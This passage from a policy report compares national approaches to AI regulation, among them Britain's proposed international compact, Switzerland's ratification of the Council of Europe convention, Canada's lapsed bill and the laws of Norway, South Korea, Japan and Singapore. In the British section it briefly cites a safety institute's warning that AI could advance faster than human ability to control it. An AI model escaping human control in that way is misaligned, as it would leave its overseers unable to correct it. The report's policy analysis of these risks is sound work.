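The compact's aim on independent experts comes closest to mutual recognition, but it does not settle whose experts count. Britain and Japan could both sign the compact and still refuse each other's test results. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. If other governments adopted them, a developer could prepare for one kind of test, and Britain would be writing rules that others follow, a better position than it could hope for in Brussels, where it has no vote.

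AISI has the resources to try. Its American counterpart receives about $10m a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press (2026). The latest British budget added £500m for AI-powered cyber defence, the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and frontier AI testing, though the government has not said how much will go to testing.

AISI also argued for urgency in a letter that Burnham read from at the committee. It said it believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham accepted that governments could not wait until November 2027 to act. If Anthropic keeps releasing versions as often as it did between June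 and November 2026, it will release four or five more before the summit.

The compact would need American and Chinese support to cover the countries where most leading models are made. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government needed an approach almost like a "coalition of the willing", the name used for the group of countries that has planned security guarantees for Ukraine. The Greek news site Enikos, which summarised the Politico article, adds that few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham will probably begin with private talks and make no major announcement in Miami.

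A compact without the United States would leave out the government that cut off foreign users in June, but it could still settle what the importing countries ask of developers, which is more than they have agreed on so far. If the United States joined, the compact would probably have to be weak enough for Trump to sign. Burnham has put off a domestic law to pursue this agreement, so Britain will have lost a year if the talks fail.

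### Switzerland: a convention in place of the AI Act

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, asked officials in November 2023 to examine ways of regulating AI. Their report gave it three options, according to PPC Land's *Switzerland releases AI regulation report with three governance approaches*. Switzerland could continue to regulate AI separately in each sector, ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and change Swiss law to match, or ratify the convention and also adopt product rules aligned with the AI Act. In February 2025 the Federal Council chose to ratify the convention without the product rules.

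The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Fifty-seven countries helped develop its AI convention, which dates from 17 May 2024, according to Wenger Vieli's *Swiss AI Regulation Takes Shape*. Governments that ratify it commit to ensuring that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention applies mainly to public authorities and those acting for them, and gives governments more freedom in how they deal with private companies. It also lets governments exclude activities that protect national security.

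The convention would cover a canton that used AI to decide who receives welfare benefits, but not a California company that trained a model able to attack computer networks. It has no threshold for the most capable models and requires no test before release. It also does not help Swiss exporters, because the EU does not accept compliance with the convention as compliance with the AI Act.

The Swiss decision is distinctive because the government has made the convention the basis of its national AI law. Britain, Norway, the EU and the United States signed the convention in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, signed for Switzerland on 27 March 2025, according to BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*.

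The government said it wanted to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and increase public trust in AI. The Swiss government overview behind the decision warned that moving closer to the AI Act would bring "new extensive obligations" and that many questions about applying the Act were still open. The business federation economiesuisse opposed copying the AI Act and cited the federal legal analysis to argue that the Act does not transfer easily to Switzerland.

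Officials had little evidence on costs. They had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered their questionnaire about the Act's effects, probably because the Act was so new. Other parts of the government were less convinced that separate sector rules would be enough. Of the 41 federal offices that answered a survey, about 80% thought that rules covering all sectors could make sense, and they wanted any such rules to be compatible with EU law.

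### The October 2026 plans and the agreement with the EU

Switzerland's Federal Council reviewed progress on 28 October 2026. Officials are drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and will open it to public consultation in spring 2027, according to the Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* shows that the government had earlier planned to start the consultation by the end of 2026. The bill goes to parliament only after the consultation, so binding rules are probably some way off.

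Alongside the law, the Swiss government wants voluntary measures such as industry standards and guidelines. It published a survey of what federal offices are doing about AI in each sector, and a guide that helps companies write their own codes of conduct. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* describes the guide as a toolkit from which companies can choose model clauses at three levels of detail. No regulator will check whether companies follow the clauses they choose.

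Swiss exporters care more about the mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with the EU. It lets Swiss bodies assess many products for the EU market, but it does not cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence an update*. A Swiss company that makes an industrial machine with an AI safety component could have the machine assessed in Switzerland but would still have to meet the AI Act separately. The EU has postponed these requirements, which gives the two sides more time to resolve this.

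The Swiss government has treated an extension of its mutual recognition agreement with the EU as possible but has not committed to it. In its February 2025 overview, it called the agreement "relevant" to the AI Act and noted that many questions about the Act's effect on outside countries remained open. CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* lists an agreement with the EU on recognising AI conformity assessments among the further measures Switzerland could take.

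Switzerland and the EU could extend their mutual recognition agreement to AI in two ways. Swiss bodies could test products directly against the AI Act, as Article 39 allows for countries that have an agreement with the EU. Or the EU could accept Swiss AI rules as equivalent to its own, but this would require matching product rules, which Switzerland has chosen not to write. The package that Switzerland signed in March 2026 commits it to follow new EU law in the areas of conformity assessment the package covers. If the two sides later added AI to those areas, Switzerland could end up adopting much of the law it declined to copy in 2025. Swiss medical device makers, who lost their recognition in 2021, might consider that an acceptable trade-off.

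Neither version would cover frontier models, because the EU issues no certificates for them. For these models, the Swiss government is relying on the international AI summit it will host in Geneva in June 2027. Rösti said in July that international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). By October, members of the lower house from every parliamentary group were asking for the summit to centre on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026).

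The government has since accepted some of their demands. On 13 November it rejected a motion by Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 others calling for talks towards a legally binding treaty on severe AI risks, though it agreed with part of its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Six days later it accepted motions asking it to work for common minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models and to support an international network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation. AWP's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* notes that the government gave no reasons for accepting them, and the lower house still has to vote.

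The two decisions are consistent with Rösti's preference for minimal rules, since a standard binds a country only as far as its government chooses to apply it. Switzerland would also need to do more domestically, because it does not belong to the network of public testing bodies and would be hosting a debate about evaluations that it does not take part in.

### Canada: partners before a statute

Canada tried to legislate earlier than Britain. In 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, along with every other unfinished government bill, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended Parliament. That June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

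Canada has since changed its position on safety, at least abroad. On 18 September 2026 Solomon brought together ministers from like-minded countries to discuss closer cooperation on AI safety. The prime minister, Mark Carney, has also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a declaration that appeared at the UN General Assembly three days later. The British and Canadian governments described these steps when they renewed their partnership on AI security in October. In their account, carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the governments mention no Canadian law on frontier models. The call is a political commitment and gives Canadian officials no power to demand a model or a safety file from a developer.

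Canada has strong reasons to act with other countries. It sends most of its goods exports to the United States, and Washington has already used that dependence against a Canadian digital law. In June 2025 Canada scrapped its tax on large digital companies, the day before the first payments were due, so that Trump would resume trade talks. Britain kept a similar tax despite the threat of tariffs. A Canadian government that wanted compulsory tests for American developers would expect similar pressure, and would find it easier to resist if several other countries were asking for the same tests.

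Canada does not yet treat any foreign approval of a frontier model as its own. Its October partnership with Britain has not changed that, though the two governments plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes. Canada is arranging access to foreign evidence before it decides whether foreign approvals should have legal force.

### Norway, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

Norway had the least freedom to choose. It belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. EU market law binds these countries once a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement. In June 2025 the Norwegian government published a draft law to implement the AI Act. Norway has no vote on EU laws, and if it refuses one, the EU can suspend the related part of the agreement. In 2011 a Norwegian government announced that it would refuse an EU directive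 on postal services, but its successor accepted it two years later. In return, Norway gets the recognition that Switzerland lacks, since a certificate from a Norwegian notified body is valid throughout the EU for the rules the agreement covers.

South Korea wrote its own law, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The strictest safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so they don't cover some models that the EU supervises closely. Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in the country, much as the EU requires. The government promised at least a year without fines. South Korea's clearest recognition arrangement is with Singapore, which accepts Korean security certificates for connected devices. Under trade pressure from Washington, South Korea agreed in a joint statement in November 2025 that its digital rules would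 not discriminate against American companies.

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, relies on cooperation and contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. In 2019 Japan and the EU recognised each other's data protection systems, after Japan agreed to extra safeguards for data arriving from Europe. Access to European data gave Japan a reason to adjust its rules, but the AI Act offers no such reward for general-purpose models.

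Singapore has no general AI law. It offers companies a voluntary testing framework, AI Verify, and in 2023 it worked with NIST to match that framework to the American one so that companies could reuse evidence. It similarly matched the levels of its security labels for connected devices to those of five partners. Singapore trades with Europe, China and the United States, and matching lets it avoid strictly choosing one side's rules and losing some business with the others.

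### What separates the cases

Four differences might explain the countries' choices: trade with the EU, closeness to the United States, a local AI industry and the capacity to test models. The table gives a rough yes or no on each for every country. The answers on local industry are a judgement, since all of these countries have some AI companies.

| Country | Close to half or more of goods exports go to the EU | Formal military ally of the US | Well-known local model developers | Member of the international testing network | Choice |
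|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly the American-owned Google DeepMind | Yes | International principles before a law |
| Switzerland | Yes | No | No | No | Law based on a human rights convention |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bill lapsed; works through partners |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | No | No | EU rules through the EEA |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own binding law |
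| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own law without fines |
| Singapore | No | No | No | Yes | Voluntary framework matched to others |

Norway, Switzerland and Britain all depend heavily on the European market, but only Norway is adopting the AI Act. The difference comes from their earlier decisions about membership of the European Economic Area (EEA), not from how much they trade with the EU. Swiss voters narrowly rejected membership in 1992, Norway joined in 1994, and Britain gave up its membership when it left the EU. Norway therefore adopts the AI Act along with the rest of the single market's rules, while British and Swiss ministers can decide on AI separately.

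Closeness to the United States has clearly influenced the United Kingdom's choice, because British officials have cited American retaliation as a reason for it. But South Korea, which hosts thousands of American troops, passed a binding law. The law's high threshold and year without fines may have made it easier for the US government to tolerate.

Norway and Switzerland, the two countries outside the testing network, have both built on a European legal text. This may be because countries without testers borrow rules while countries with testers feel able to wait, or because Norway and Switzerland are small European countries that sell mainly to the EU. Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations.

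Four yes-or-no factors allow 16 combinations, and these seven countries cover only five. Canada, South Korea and Japan have the same four answers but made different choices, so something outside the table must explain the difference. Some of it was chance, since Canada might have an AI law today if Trudeau had not suspended Parliament when he did.

Comparing two decisions by the same country is more informative. At the Brussels summit in November 2026, the British government agreed to join its carbon market to the EU's from 2028, a week after ruling out alignment with the EU on AI. Britain's trade with the EU and its closeness to the United States were the same in both decisions. But Britain gets AI models from American suppliers, whose government can withhold them, and it has no such dependence for carbon permits. The comparison covers only one government in one month, and ministers may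 also have thought the AI Act was a poor law. Still, it fits the anonymous official's statement in November that Britain turned the Act down partly to keep its testers' access to American models.
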